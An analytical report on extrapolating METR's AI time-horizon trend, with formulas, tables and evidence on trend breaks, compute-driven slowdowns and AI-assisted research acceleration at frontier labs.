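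ErnestScribbler reached a similar conclusion in November 2026 with a different method. METR's main analysis treats the time each task takes a human as exactly known. The reanalysis instead accounted for uncertainty from people who failed a task, tasks with only a few attempts, and tasks that nobody completed, and carried it through to the final trend. This widened the intervals for individual horizons by 14%, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

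Correcting for failed attempts shows why the slope is so stable. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, so a task that several people failed can look shorter than it should. Accounting for the failures raised horizons by 28–47%, but nearly all of that correction shifts the whole trend line up rather than changing its slope. Even if the oldest model were at one end of that range and the newest at the other, the gap between their horizons would change by only a fifth of a doubling.

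ErnestScribbler describes a bias that could change the slope but cannot be tested with the public data. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. They would have worked faster than the people who did the easy tasks, making the hard tasks look too short. The measured horizons of recent models would then also be too short, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. METR expects random errors in the longest tasks to cause the opposite bias. We cannot tell which bias is larger without more detail on who attempted which task. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

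### Whether human time measures difficulty evenly

Even with perfectly timed tasks, the slope could be misleading if difficulty for an AI did not rise steadily with human time. METR's standard curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian examined this assumption using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced it with a spline, a flexible curve that could be steep in some places and flat in others, provided that longer tasks never became easier on average.

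Their fuller model uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker (here, an AI system) and the difficulty of each question (here, a task) together. The spline predicts a task's difficulty from its length, and the model then allows for differences between task families and between individual tasks. It also allows for repeated attempts tending to end the same way. An AI's attempts at a task all pass or all fail 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent, so an eighth attempt adds much less information than an independent one would.

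Nguyen and Fithian compared the methods by dividing the task families into five groups, fitting each model on four and predicting results on the fifth. Both a simple spline model and the fuller one scored better than the standard approach on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era. For some of these systems, the new horizon estimate fell outside METR's 95% interval.

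Those systems are near the start of the post-2023 window, so they strongly affect the slope. Even so, the study gives some support to METR's trend. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their fuller model's ability estimates without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these were almost identical to METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's method, which smooths over the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, seems to have tracked underlying ability more closely than the time horizon as defined. The faster growth since 2023 therefore also appears in the ability estimates, and the flat stretch alone cannot explain it. Nguyen and Fithian do not calculate a new doubling time or dispute that growth has been exponential.

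The relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is could change beyond the 30-hour limit of TH1.1. If difficulty rises slowly beyond that point, horizons will lengthen quickly and the doubling time will shrink even if ability improves at the same pace as before. If difficulty rises steeply, growth will appear to slow. Part of the difference between January's doubling time of 131 days and November's 110 could therefore come from the longer tasks in TH2.

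## What moving the break date does

An estimated doubling time describes only the period covered by the data. A forecaster who expects growth to slow also needs a break date and a doubling time for the period after it. These assumptions can delay the projected date of reaching a capability target by years, but they don't change it if the trend reaches the target before the break.

### The two-rate formula

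Growth begins with doubling time D₁ and changes to D₂ at the break date, B. By then the horizon has doubled B/D₁ times. If the target needs no more doublings than that, the trend reaches it before the break, after D₁ · N months, and the break has no effect. Otherwise N − B/D₁ doublings remain, and each takes D₂ months. The wait is then

T = B + D₂ · (N − B/D₁)

which rearranges to

T = D₂ · N − B · (D₂/D₁ − 1)

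The term D₂ · N is how long it would take to reach the target if growth had been slow from the beginning. Each month of fast growth replaces D₂/D₁ months of slow growth, so it shortens the wait by D₂/D₁ − 1 months. If the doubling time doubles at the break, moving the break one month later brings the target forward by one month, and if the doubling time quadruples, by three months.

The number of doublings to go, N, does not appear in that saving. Postponing the break by a month therefore brings every target beyond it forward by the same amount. The cost of the slowdown itself does depend on distance. Compared with a trend that never breaks, the delay is

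(D₂ − D₁) · (N − B/D₁)

or the extra months per doubling times the doublings left at the break. Another way to calculate it is to take the time that the fast trend would still have needed at the break and multiply it by D₂/D₁ − 1.

The same formula applies when growth speeds up after the break. If the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.5, postponing the break by a month delays the target by half a month. The delay can never be more than a month for each month of postponement, because growth continues at the old rate in the meantime. If growth slows after the break, moving the break a month earlier can delay the target by any number of months, depending on how much the doubling time rises.

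### A grid of break dates

The table applies the formula to Claude Opus 4.5, starting from 320 minutes in November 2025. The doubling time before the break is 3.5 months, close to the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November 2026. After the break it is either seven months, a little longer than the doubling time for the whole period since 2019, or 14 months, a much sharper slowdown. Waits are in months.

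| Break after | Working month, D₂ = 7 | Working month, D₂ = 14 | Working year, D₂ = 7 | Working year, D₂ = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 28.8 | 51.6 | 53.9 | 101.7 |
| 12 months | 22.8 | 33.6 | 47.9 | 83.7 |
| 18 months | 17.4 | 17.4 | 41.9 | 65.7 |
| 24 months | 17.4 | 17.4 | 35.9 | 47.7 |
| No break | 17.4 | 17.4 | 29.9 | 29.9 |

The projected date for the working-year target is different in every row. Moving the break from 12 months to 24 brings that date forward by one year, from November 2029 to November 2028, if growth slows to seven-month doublings. If it slows to 14-month doublings, the date comes forward by three years, from November 2032 to November 2029.

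The projection reaches a working month after 17.4 months, in May 2027, unless the break comes before then. A forecaster interested only in that target can ignore any slowdown expected after that date, however severe. A break after 12 months delays the target by 5.4 or 16.2 months, depending on D₂.

A trend break changes the projected dates only for time horizons longer than the one the fast trend has reached by the break. That horizon is 57 hours if the break comes after 12 months, and 618 hours, or 3.7 working months, if it comes after 24 months.

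*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post on LessWrong, projects a one-month horizon by the end of 2027 if the doubling time is four months, and by the end of 2029 if it is seven. It also warns that growth in computing power may slow around 2030, which would be too late to change either date. The post advises against extending either trend much past one working month, partly because of this possible slowdown and partly because AI may by then be speeding up its own development.

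A target close to the break is less certain to be reached before it than the table suggests. The trend reaches the working month less than three weeks before a break at 18 months, and only if D₁ is 3.5 months. With METR's estimate of 130.8 days for models released since 2023, the trend would take 21.3 months without a break. A break at 18 months would therefore come first, and the trend would reach the working month at 23.5 months, assuming seven-month doublings after the break.

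Near this boundary, using the average break date can also understate the expected wait. Suppose a forecaster thinks that breaks after 12 and 24 months are equally likely, with D₂ at seven months. The expected wait for the working month is the average of 22.8 and 17.4 months, or 20.1 months. Putting the average break date, 18 months, into the formula gives 17.4 months, which is too short because it leaves out the delay that an early break would cause. For the working year both methods give 41.9 months, because the target comes after the break in either case.

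### Higher success rates are farther targets

A target at a higher success rate also takes longer to reach. If Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is one fifth of its 50% horizon, it starts at 64 minutes and needs 2.3 more doublings than the 50% horizon does to reach any given length. On the unbroken 3.5-month trend, the 80% horizon reaches one working month after 25.5 months. A break after 24 months does not affect the 50% target, but it delays the 80% target by 1.5 months if D₂ is seven months and by 4.6 months if D₂ is 14 months. If the break comes after 12 months and D₂ is seven months, the delay is 13.5 months, two and a half times the delay at 50%.

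Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found the same pattern in a projection that runs past 2030. They use a model in which computing power drives algorithmic progress. Combining it with the steady past growth of both computing power and the horizon, they derive that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of the computing power used for research and training. They project that computing power from OpenAI's spending forecasts, which imply growth at about the past rate until roughly 2028 and slower growth afterwards. Compared with the simple trend, the 50% horizon then reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029. The 80% horizon reaches it seven years later than on the simple trend, because it lags behind the 50% horizon and has to cover more of the distance at the slower pace.

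They call the scenario mainly illustrative, but their delays give a rough idea of the slowdown. The delay is about two years for a one-week horizon at 50% and about four for a one-month horizon. If a week is 40 hours, the two horizons are about two doublings apart, which takes 14 months at the historical rate. The extra two years of delay bring that to about 38 months, or a doubling time of around 19 months. The delays are given in whole years, so the true figure could differ considerably, but this estimate suggests a sharper slowdown than either one in the table.

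### What a fast phase leaves behind

After the break, the horizon grows at the slow rate but from a higher level than slow growth alone would have reached. Regrouping the exponent in the two-rate formula shows by how much:

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/D₂) · 2^(B · (1/D₁ − 1/D₂))

The last factor does not contain t, so it is the same on every later date. On a logarithmic chart, the line after the break therefore runs parallel to and above the line for uninterrupted slow growth. With a doubling time of 3.5 months before the break and seven months after it, each month of fast growth raises all later values by 10%. If the later doubling time is 14 months, each fast month raises them by 16%.

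The LessWrong essay *METR Time Horizons* illustrated this in February 2026 with a chart of three lines. One doubles every seven months, one doubles every 3.5 months, and one starts at the faster rate but slows back to seven months by the end of 2026. In the next table, all three start from Claude Opus 4.5, and the slowdown is a sharp break at the end of 2026.

| Doubling time | Horizon in late January 2028 | One working month | One working year |
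|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months throughout | 70 hours | October 2028 | November 2030 |
| 3.5 months until the end of 2026, then 7 | 259 hours | September 2027 | October 2029 |
| 3.5 months throughout | 919 hours | May 2027 | May 2028 |

The essay projects horizons of about six months in early 2028 if the fast pace lasts, and 919 hours is 5.5 working months. The line that slows down reaches a horizon of one working month four months after the fast line does, and a horizon of one working year 17 months after.

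The essay also considers the possibility that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 was exceptional, and calculates that two years of it would still leave horizons about ten times longer than they would have been otherwise. The arithmetic is right. In 24 months the horizon doubles 6.86 times at the fast rate and 3.43 times at the slow one, and the extra 3.43 doublings multiply it by 10.8. At the slow rate of seven months per doubling, those extra doublings would have taken another 24 months, which matches the essay's estimate that the fast phase skipped about two years of normal progress.

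The factor of ten is sensitive to the fast rate, however. The essay's 3.5-month doubling time is a compromise between a three-month trend and a four-month one. Two years of four-month doublings leave horizons only six times longer, a lead of 18 months, while three-month doublings leave them 24 times longer, a lead of 32 months.

By METR's measurements, the real gain was somewhat less than tenfold. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes. If that had doubled every seven months, it would have reached 41 minutes by the release of Claude Opus 4.5, whose measured horizon of 320 minutes is 7.8 times as long. The same calculation from the March 2023 version, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, gives 86 minutes and a gain of 3.7 times. Part of the growth in the fast phase therefore made up for slow growth in 2023.

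The tenfold gain may not be permanent either. It lasts if growth returns to the rate it would have had without the fast phase. But if growth slows to 14-month doublings when it would otherwise have stayed at seven-month doublings, the lead shrinks by one doubling every 14 months and disappears after about four years.

A projection that begins in November 2025 starts from 320 minutes, which already includes the gains of 2024 and 2025. Adding a factor of ten for those gains would count them twice, so B should include only fast growth after the starting point.

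Once a fast phase is over, it has the same effect on later dates as a single jump in level. According to a comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, if the acceleration stops soon, it will have moved the long-run trend forward once, by less than a year. At that post's doubling times of four and seven months, each month of the fast phase gains three quarters of a month on the slower trend, so a lead of less than a year implies a fast phase of less than 16 months. The comment and the essay describe the same mechanism but assume different rates and durations.

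Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimates a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with roughly 210 historically, but adds that the data would also fit a one-time bump at OpenAI's o3 followed by growth near the old rate. A forecaster who mistakes such a bump for a lasting speedup will use too short a D₁ from then on.

### How the parameters interact

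In a projection with one rate, an extra month of doubling time delays the target by N months. With a break, the two doubling times share that influence. An extra month in D₂ adds one month for each doubling left at the break, so the total is N − B/D₁. An error in D₁ changes how many doublings take place before the break, and the trend has to make up any missing ones at the slow rate. If the true value is D₁′, the target moves by

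D₂ · B · (1/D₁ − 1/D₁′)

months, in proportion to the length of the fast phase. The next table shows how several changes would delay the working-year horizon, starting from doubling times of 3.5 and seven months.

| Change | Delay with no break | Delay with a break after 12 months | Delay with a break after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| D₁ is 4 months instead of 3.5 | 4.3 months | 3.0 months | 6.0 months |
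| D₂ is 8 months instead of 7 | none | 5.1 months | 1.7 months |
| The break comes six months earlier | none | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| The starting level is half the measured one | 3.5 months | 7.0 months | 7.0 months |

If the break comes early, a forecaster gains most from a better estimate of the later rate, because most of the doublings still lie ahead. Small errors of the same percentage in the current and later rates matter equally if the break comes when half the doublings are complete, which on the way to a working year is after 4.3 doublings, or 15 months. If the break comes later than that, the current rate matters more.

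The two errors also compound, because the doublings missed in the fast phase must happen in the slow phase, where each takes longer than expected. With a break after 24 months, changing D₁ to four months and D₂ to eight delays the target by 8.6 months, while the delays from making each change alone add up to 7.7 months.

A break also increases the effect of errors in the starting level. On an unbroken trend, halving that level adds one fast doubling, or 3.5 months, to the projection. If the break comes on a fixed date, the fast phase can't last longer, so the extra doubling comes after the break and takes seven months. METR's 20% correction, applied in full to Claude Opus 4.5, would delay the working year by 2.3 months instead of 1.1.

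How much a possible slowdown should worry a forecaster depends on when it would begin. Redwood Research extended a 170-day doubling time to an 80% horizon of one month and projected a wait of four years. The post expresses little confidence in that extrapolation, partly because growth in computing power will probably begin to slow near the end of the period. If the doubling time doubled six months before the projected date, the target would arrive only six months late, but if it doubled two years into the four-year wait, the delay would be two years.

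## Why a break is expected and how it is dated

Forecasters find a past break statistically, by looking for the point at which the measured rate of progress changed. There is no data on a future break, so they have to date it from a theory of what drives progress. They name a cause, such as the end of rapid growth in computing power, and work out when it should take effect.

### A slowdown derived from computing power

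Whitfill and colleagues, whose scenario delays a one-month horizon by four years, start from a simple account of where horizons come from. A model's 50% horizon Y depends on how much calculation went into its training, C, and on how good the algorithms were, A:

Y = F(A · C)

A works as a multiplier. If it doubles, a developer gets the same horizon from half the calculation. Algorithms improve through experiments, at the rate

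dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

where E is experimental compute, the calculation a developer spends on trying out ideas. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and a positive β means that progress gets harder as algorithms improve. The form comes from a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experimental compute raises that rate, and better algorithms lower it. The two effects balance when A grows λ/β times as fast as E. Compute is growing so quickly that any departure from this balance halves within months.

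Suppose that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a developer's research compute. Then

growth rate of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates. In this model that is possible only if γ is constant, and a constant γ makes the growth of the horizon proportional to the growth of compute. If compute growth halves, the doubling time doubles.

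The paper's estimate of γ is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute lengthens the horizon 2.8 times. A separate estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95, which means better algorithms add nearly as much again, and the whole factor comes to 0.89. The horizon should therefore grow almost as fast as compute, and OpenAI's two trend lines do have nearly the same slope.

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. The models in each family share their algorithms but differ in compute, so if γ is constant, plotting log horizon against log compute should give straight lines with the same slope. They inferred Qwen's horizons from ordinary benchmarks and measured Llama's on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. Across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single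 slope explained most of the variation within each group (R² = 0.906).

The points leveled off at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which is too little for the largest. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949. Whitfill and colleagues call the result broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it comes from only two model families. The result also bears only on the link from training compute to horizon, and does not show that algorithms improve in proportion to experimental compute.

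A curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better still, at 0.972. Under this curve, each further doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the last, so the slowdown is worse and the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

### From spending plans to a break date

The break date in this model comes from OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and that growth after 2030 would continue at the pace of 2029–2030. On these assumptions, compute growth slows from about 2028.

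The two-rate formula roughly reproduces the gap between the four-year delay at 50% and the seven-year delay at 80%. If the doubling time lengthens from seven months to about 19, each doubling that remains after the break takes about a year longer. The 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so it has 2.0 to 2.6 more doublings left. This adds about 2.0 to 2.6 years to the four-year delay, for a total of a little over six years.

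The same slowdown delays the projection from Claude Opus 4.5 much less, because the recent trend is faster. If the doubling time is 3.5 months until the start of 2028 and then lengthens in the same proportion, to 9.5 months, the trend reaches a working month in May 2027, before the break. It reaches a working year in January 2029 instead of May 2028, a delay of eight months. At an 80% success rate, starting from 64 minutes, it reaches a working year in November 2030 instead of January 2029, a delay of 22 months.

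Plans made in 2025 may not hold, so current figures are a useful check. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (1.3 doublings), down from roughly sixfold in 2023 (2.6 doublings). Growth in horizons sped up, though it should have halved if horizons simply followed chip sales.

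However, chip sales only roughly approximate the quantity in the model. They cover the whole industry, and many of the chips serve customers. A developer can also keep its research compute growing for a while by taking a larger share of the supply. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), also from Epoch AI, estimates how many AI agents all the chips sold to date could run. A forecaster who dates a slowdown from "compute growth" must first choose between such figures, which differ by almost a factor of two in annual growth.

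### The assumption about labor

The result depends on leaving researchers out of the second equation. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute limits algorithmic progress and that labor, whether human or AI, does not. This assumption rules out any process in which AI research speeds itself up without limit. They add that their model is accurate only if this assumption is a good approximation, or only until such a process begins.

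An appendix extends the model so that progress also depends on human researchers. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If that continues, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so ordinary hiring hardly changes the forecast. AI systems that do research could add labor far faster than hiring.

### When reinforcement learning stops being cheap to scale

*METR Time Horizons* bases the date of its slowdown on a different cause. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of the cost of training a model, so developers could multiply their spending on it many times while their total spending rose much more slowly. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the budget, spending on it can grow no faster than the budget does. In February 2026, the essay estimated that the fast phase would probably last not much more than another year.

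The date follows from two quantities that developers keep private: the share of compute that reinforcement learning takes now, and how fast that share is rising. If the share is r, it reaches a level s after

ln(s / r) / (g_R − g_T)

years, where g_R and g_T are the continuous growth rates of compute for reinforcement learning and of total compute. Take a total that grows 3.5-fold a year and a starting share of 1%, both chosen for illustration. If reinforcement learning grows tenfold a year, it reaches half the total after 3.7 years. If it grows a hundredfold a year, it gets there in 14 months. From a starting share of 5%, the waits are 2.2 years and eight months. An outsider who can only guess at the inputs can't date this break to within a year.

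Readers of the essay disagreed about whether the slowdown had already begun. One commenter thought it had, because METR's 80% horizons seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rise quickly as reinforcement learning grew, and return to the earlier slope after o3, though from a higher level. The 50% horizons showed no clear slowdown, and someone replied asking for more data before calling it a trend.

The November 2026 estimate by Kinniment and colleagues, a doubling time of 3.6 months, shows no sign of a return to seven-month doublings, although a single straight-line fit would be slow to show one. A return in 2027 is still possible. The argument for a ceiling is sound, but it establishes the order of events much more firmly than the year.

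### A speed-up inside Anthropic

Breaks towards faster growth also need a cause, and the leading candidate is the labor that Whitfill and colleagues left out. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied data on unreleased models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

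METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true ratio were closer to 1.3 or to 3. The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The choice of method adds to that uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Rodriguez, who presented the findings on a podcast by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, METR has two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than theirs.

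METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It attributes most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. If the contributions add up, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in pace (from 1.0 to 1.9), and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. But METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the break began, according to the assessment as quoted by thezvi.

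There is plenty of evidence that AI helps individual researchers, but it is hard to convert into a rate of progress. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, infers from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In informal polls, staff put their own speed-up as high as twelvefold. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same amount.

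Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can only partly check the 1.9 figure and can hardly check the 80% figure at all. The 80% is best read as the judgment of informed outsiders, since no published calculation supports it.

Two rival readings cast doubt on the break without disputing the scores. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Rodriguez cites, points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump. Allowing for the jump leaves growth about 1.4 times as fast, somewhat below the 1.63 that dprkay found with a similar correction. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores are just the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic left unredacted, not the main reason for its conclusion. That may well be true, but the size of the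 break then rests on evidence that outsiders can't see.

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different doubt in November 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that dates from 2024. Progress at the frontier of the ordinary ECI also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, but that acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up in a similar way until late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up once, by about a factor of two. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's break, so perhaps both breaks came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted a year later.

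When two companies double their pace one after the other, the faster company takes over the lead, so the frontier does not become four times as fast. If reinforcement learning caused Anthropic's break, that fast phase should also end when reinforcement learning's share of compute reaches its ceiling. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within twelve months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times and it is not confident in this finding.

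### A steady rate at Google DeepMind

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

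Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind later complicated this by calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. He made the statement in an interview published on 29 November, which The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). DeepMind and Anthropic also use different indexes, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Still, DeepMind's report is a warning against inferring a break from the amount of code that AI writes.

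The model of Whitfill and colleagues would lead a forecaster to expect a steady rate, with one high score explained by extra compute. Anthropic's record fits that expectation badly. The model forecasts by multiplying future compute growth by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. If Anthropic's pace nearly doubled without faster growth in training compute, that ratio changed within a year. Faster growth in experimental compute could explain part of the change, since METR's public conclusion covers only training compute.

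Adding AI labor to the model does not easily close the gap. In the version of the model that includes researchers, a one-time doubling of their effective output eventually lengthens the horizon by only 22%, because ideas get harder to find. A lasting speed-up requires labor that keeps growing. If compute grows 3.5-fold a year and index scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the horizon, effective research labor would have to grow about 25-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, for progress to be 1.9 times as fast.

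Growth that fast is conceivable for AI labor, though it far exceeds a doubling of each researcher's output. The calculation also uses parameters estimated from OpenAI's past, which may not apply to Anthropic now. Either way, the ratio is too unstable to use for a forecast into the 2030s.

Halving compute growth would still double the doubling time at the new ratio, but from a shorter starting value. The finding therefore casts more doubt on the model's dates than on the claim that slower compute growth means slower progress.

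### Finding a break in past data

The 2024 acceleration is the best-studied break, but analysts still disagree about its date and size. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, by how well each predicts later data. It applies these curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools.

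Progress accelerated on the first three measures. Two separate lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could easily have gone undetected.

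Epoch AI dates the break in the ECI to April 2024 and the break in METR's horizon to October 2024. In a later analysis, it starts the ECI's faster trend in September 2024, with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, and estimates that trend at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The table sets these estimates beside those for Anthropic.

| Analysis | Measure | Start of the faster pace | Later pace divided by earlier pace |
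|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | ECI | April 2024 | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI | METR's 50% horizon | October 2024 | 1.4 |
| Epoch AI | ECI, reasoning and other models separately | September 2024 | 2.3 |
| Bot Mutiny, on METR's assessment | Anthropic's index | October 2025 | 1.9 |
| Rodriguez, on Ord's reading | Anthropic's index, with a jump at Mythos | October 2025 | 1.4 |

A ratio of 1.4 shortens a seven-month doubling time to five months, and a ratio of 1.9 shortens it to 3.7 months. Over the 8.55 doublings from 320 minutes to a working year, the difference adds up to 11 months.

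Part of the trouble is that Epoch AI's two lines are based on few models, 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 others. o1-mini also scored 6.6 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released less than three months earlier, a gap equal to more than a year of progress at the slower rate. An analysis that allows for a jump attributes less of the gain to the slope than one that makes the two lines meet.

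A trend break can take about a year to detect. Suppose six models released over 18 months follow a seven-month doubling time, with a scatter of about half a doubling around the trend line. The doubling time then falls to 3.5 months. After six months and three new models, the change in slope is 1.2 times its standard error, which could easily be chance. After a year and four new models, it is 2.2 times, just past the usual threshold of two. It reaches three times after 18 months and six new models.

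That example assumes the analyst knows when the break happened. In practice, analysts look at the chart, pick the date where the line seems to bend, and test that date, which makes a chance bend look significant. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, an analyst who runs ten independent tests and keeps the strongest result has a 40% risk. Tests of neighboring dates share most of their data, so the real risk is lower than 40% but well above 5%.

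Epoch AI partly guarded against this by accepting a break in one of its curves only when the improvement in fit outweighed a penalty for added complexity. Dividing models by type avoids the need to search for a break date, but analysts chose that division already knowing how well reasoning models had done.

The choice of the earlier period has a similar effect. According to Infobae, METR acknowledges that progress in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, a return to the normal pace would look like a speed-up.

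Estimates from a single new model are weaker still, because one model's results cannot distinguish a jump from a change in slope. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post about Mythos Preview, settled on a speed-up of about threefold, based on Anthropic's own estimates for that model, which ranged from 1.86 to 4.28. It then shortened the doubling time of the 50% horizon from three months to one. METR's November estimate of that doubling time was 3.6 months.

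### Bends that depend on the scale

Whether a trend line bends depends on the scale of the vertical axis. Steady doubling is a straight line on a logarithmic axis but curves steeply upwards on a linear axis in hours. Any record of improvement will look straight on some scale. For example, if each level of capability is scored by the date on which the best model first reached it, progress is exactly one year per year, with no breaks. That scale ranks the models in the same order as any other, although nobody would choose it.

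Some critics of these charts conclude that capability has no natural scale. Benchmarks show fairly reliably which of two models is better, but they don't measure how much better in a unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same amount of warming at any temperature.

The ECI gets its units from an assumed S-shaped curve linking a model's ability to its benchmark scores. Another curve could fit the scores about as well but stretch some intervals on the scale relative to others. Time horizons are measured in real units, but hours of human work are not obviously units of ability. In hours, the increase from Claude Opus 4.5 (5.3 hours) to Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) was larger than all the progress before it.

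Taking logarithms removes that absurdity, but it can't show that each doubling is an equal gain in ability. On this argument, the acceleration of 2024 could come from the tests themselves. METR's set combines very short tasks with much longer ones. If a given gain in ability raises scores more on the long tasks, steady progress will look like acceleration when models move from the short tasks to the long ones. Many of the benchmarks added to the ECI from 2024 on test multi-step reasoning, which the new models were best at. Both measures would then be distorted in the same way, and their agreement would be weaker evidence of a real acceleration.

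The argument is strongest against claims about general capability, such as "AI is now improving twice as fast", but it does not show that every break is an illusion. A distortion in the scale should bend every developer's line at the same score. OpenAI's line turned upwards at an ECI score in the 130s, while Anthropic's passed through those scores without a lasting change of pace and turned upwards a year later, nearer 150. A distorted scale alone could not produce this pattern, although a change in the benchmarks that happened to favor one developer still could.

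Much of the dispute does not affect projections of the time horizon. The date on which a model first completes half of all month-long tasks does not depend on how the axis is drawn. To project that date, a forecaster needs a pattern in METR's measurements that continues, whatever those measurements imply about ability. In this narrower sense, a break means that the doubling time no longer predicts the next horizons.

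## When the doubling time itself drifts

Growth can change gradually rather than on a single date. Spending on computing power could level off over several years, or AI could take over research one task at a time. Instead of a break date, a forecaster then has to assume a factor by which the growth rate or the doubling time changes at each step. Long-range projections are extremely sensitive to this factor, and past data hardly constrain it.

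The same sum covers both slowing and accelerating growth. If r lies between 0 and 1, then

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The series has infinitely many terms but a finite total. If growth is slowing, each term is the number of doublings gained in a month, so the total caps the horizon. If growth is accelerating, each term is the number of months a doubling takes, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The total is 10 for r = 0.9, 20 for r = 0.95 and 100 for r = 0.99.

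### Growth that fades

Statisticians call a projection with steadily shrinking growth a damped trend. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, write the forecast m periods ahead as

latest level + trend · (φ + φ² + … + φ^m)

If the damping parameter φ is 1, the forecast is a straight line. If φ is between 0 and 1, each period adds less than the one before, and the forecast levels off at the latest level plus trend · φ/(1 − φ).

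For the time horizon, the level is the logarithm of the horizon and the trend is the number of doublings per month. A doubling time of 3.5 months gives a trend of 0.286 doublings a month. A horizon of one working year is 8.55 doublings above that of Claude Opus 4.5. If the trend shrinks by 3% a month, 9.2 doublings remain in total, so the horizon reaches a working year after about 85 months. If the trend shrinks by 5% a month, only 5.4 doublings remain, and the horizon never reaches a working year.

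| Monthly shrinkage in growth | Doublings still to come | Ceiling on the horizon | Wait for one working month | Wait for one working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | unlimited | none | 17.4 months | 29.9 months |
| 1% | 28.3 | over 800,000 working years | 19.2 months | 35.8 months |
| 2% | 14.0 | 44 working years | 21.7 months | 46.7 months |
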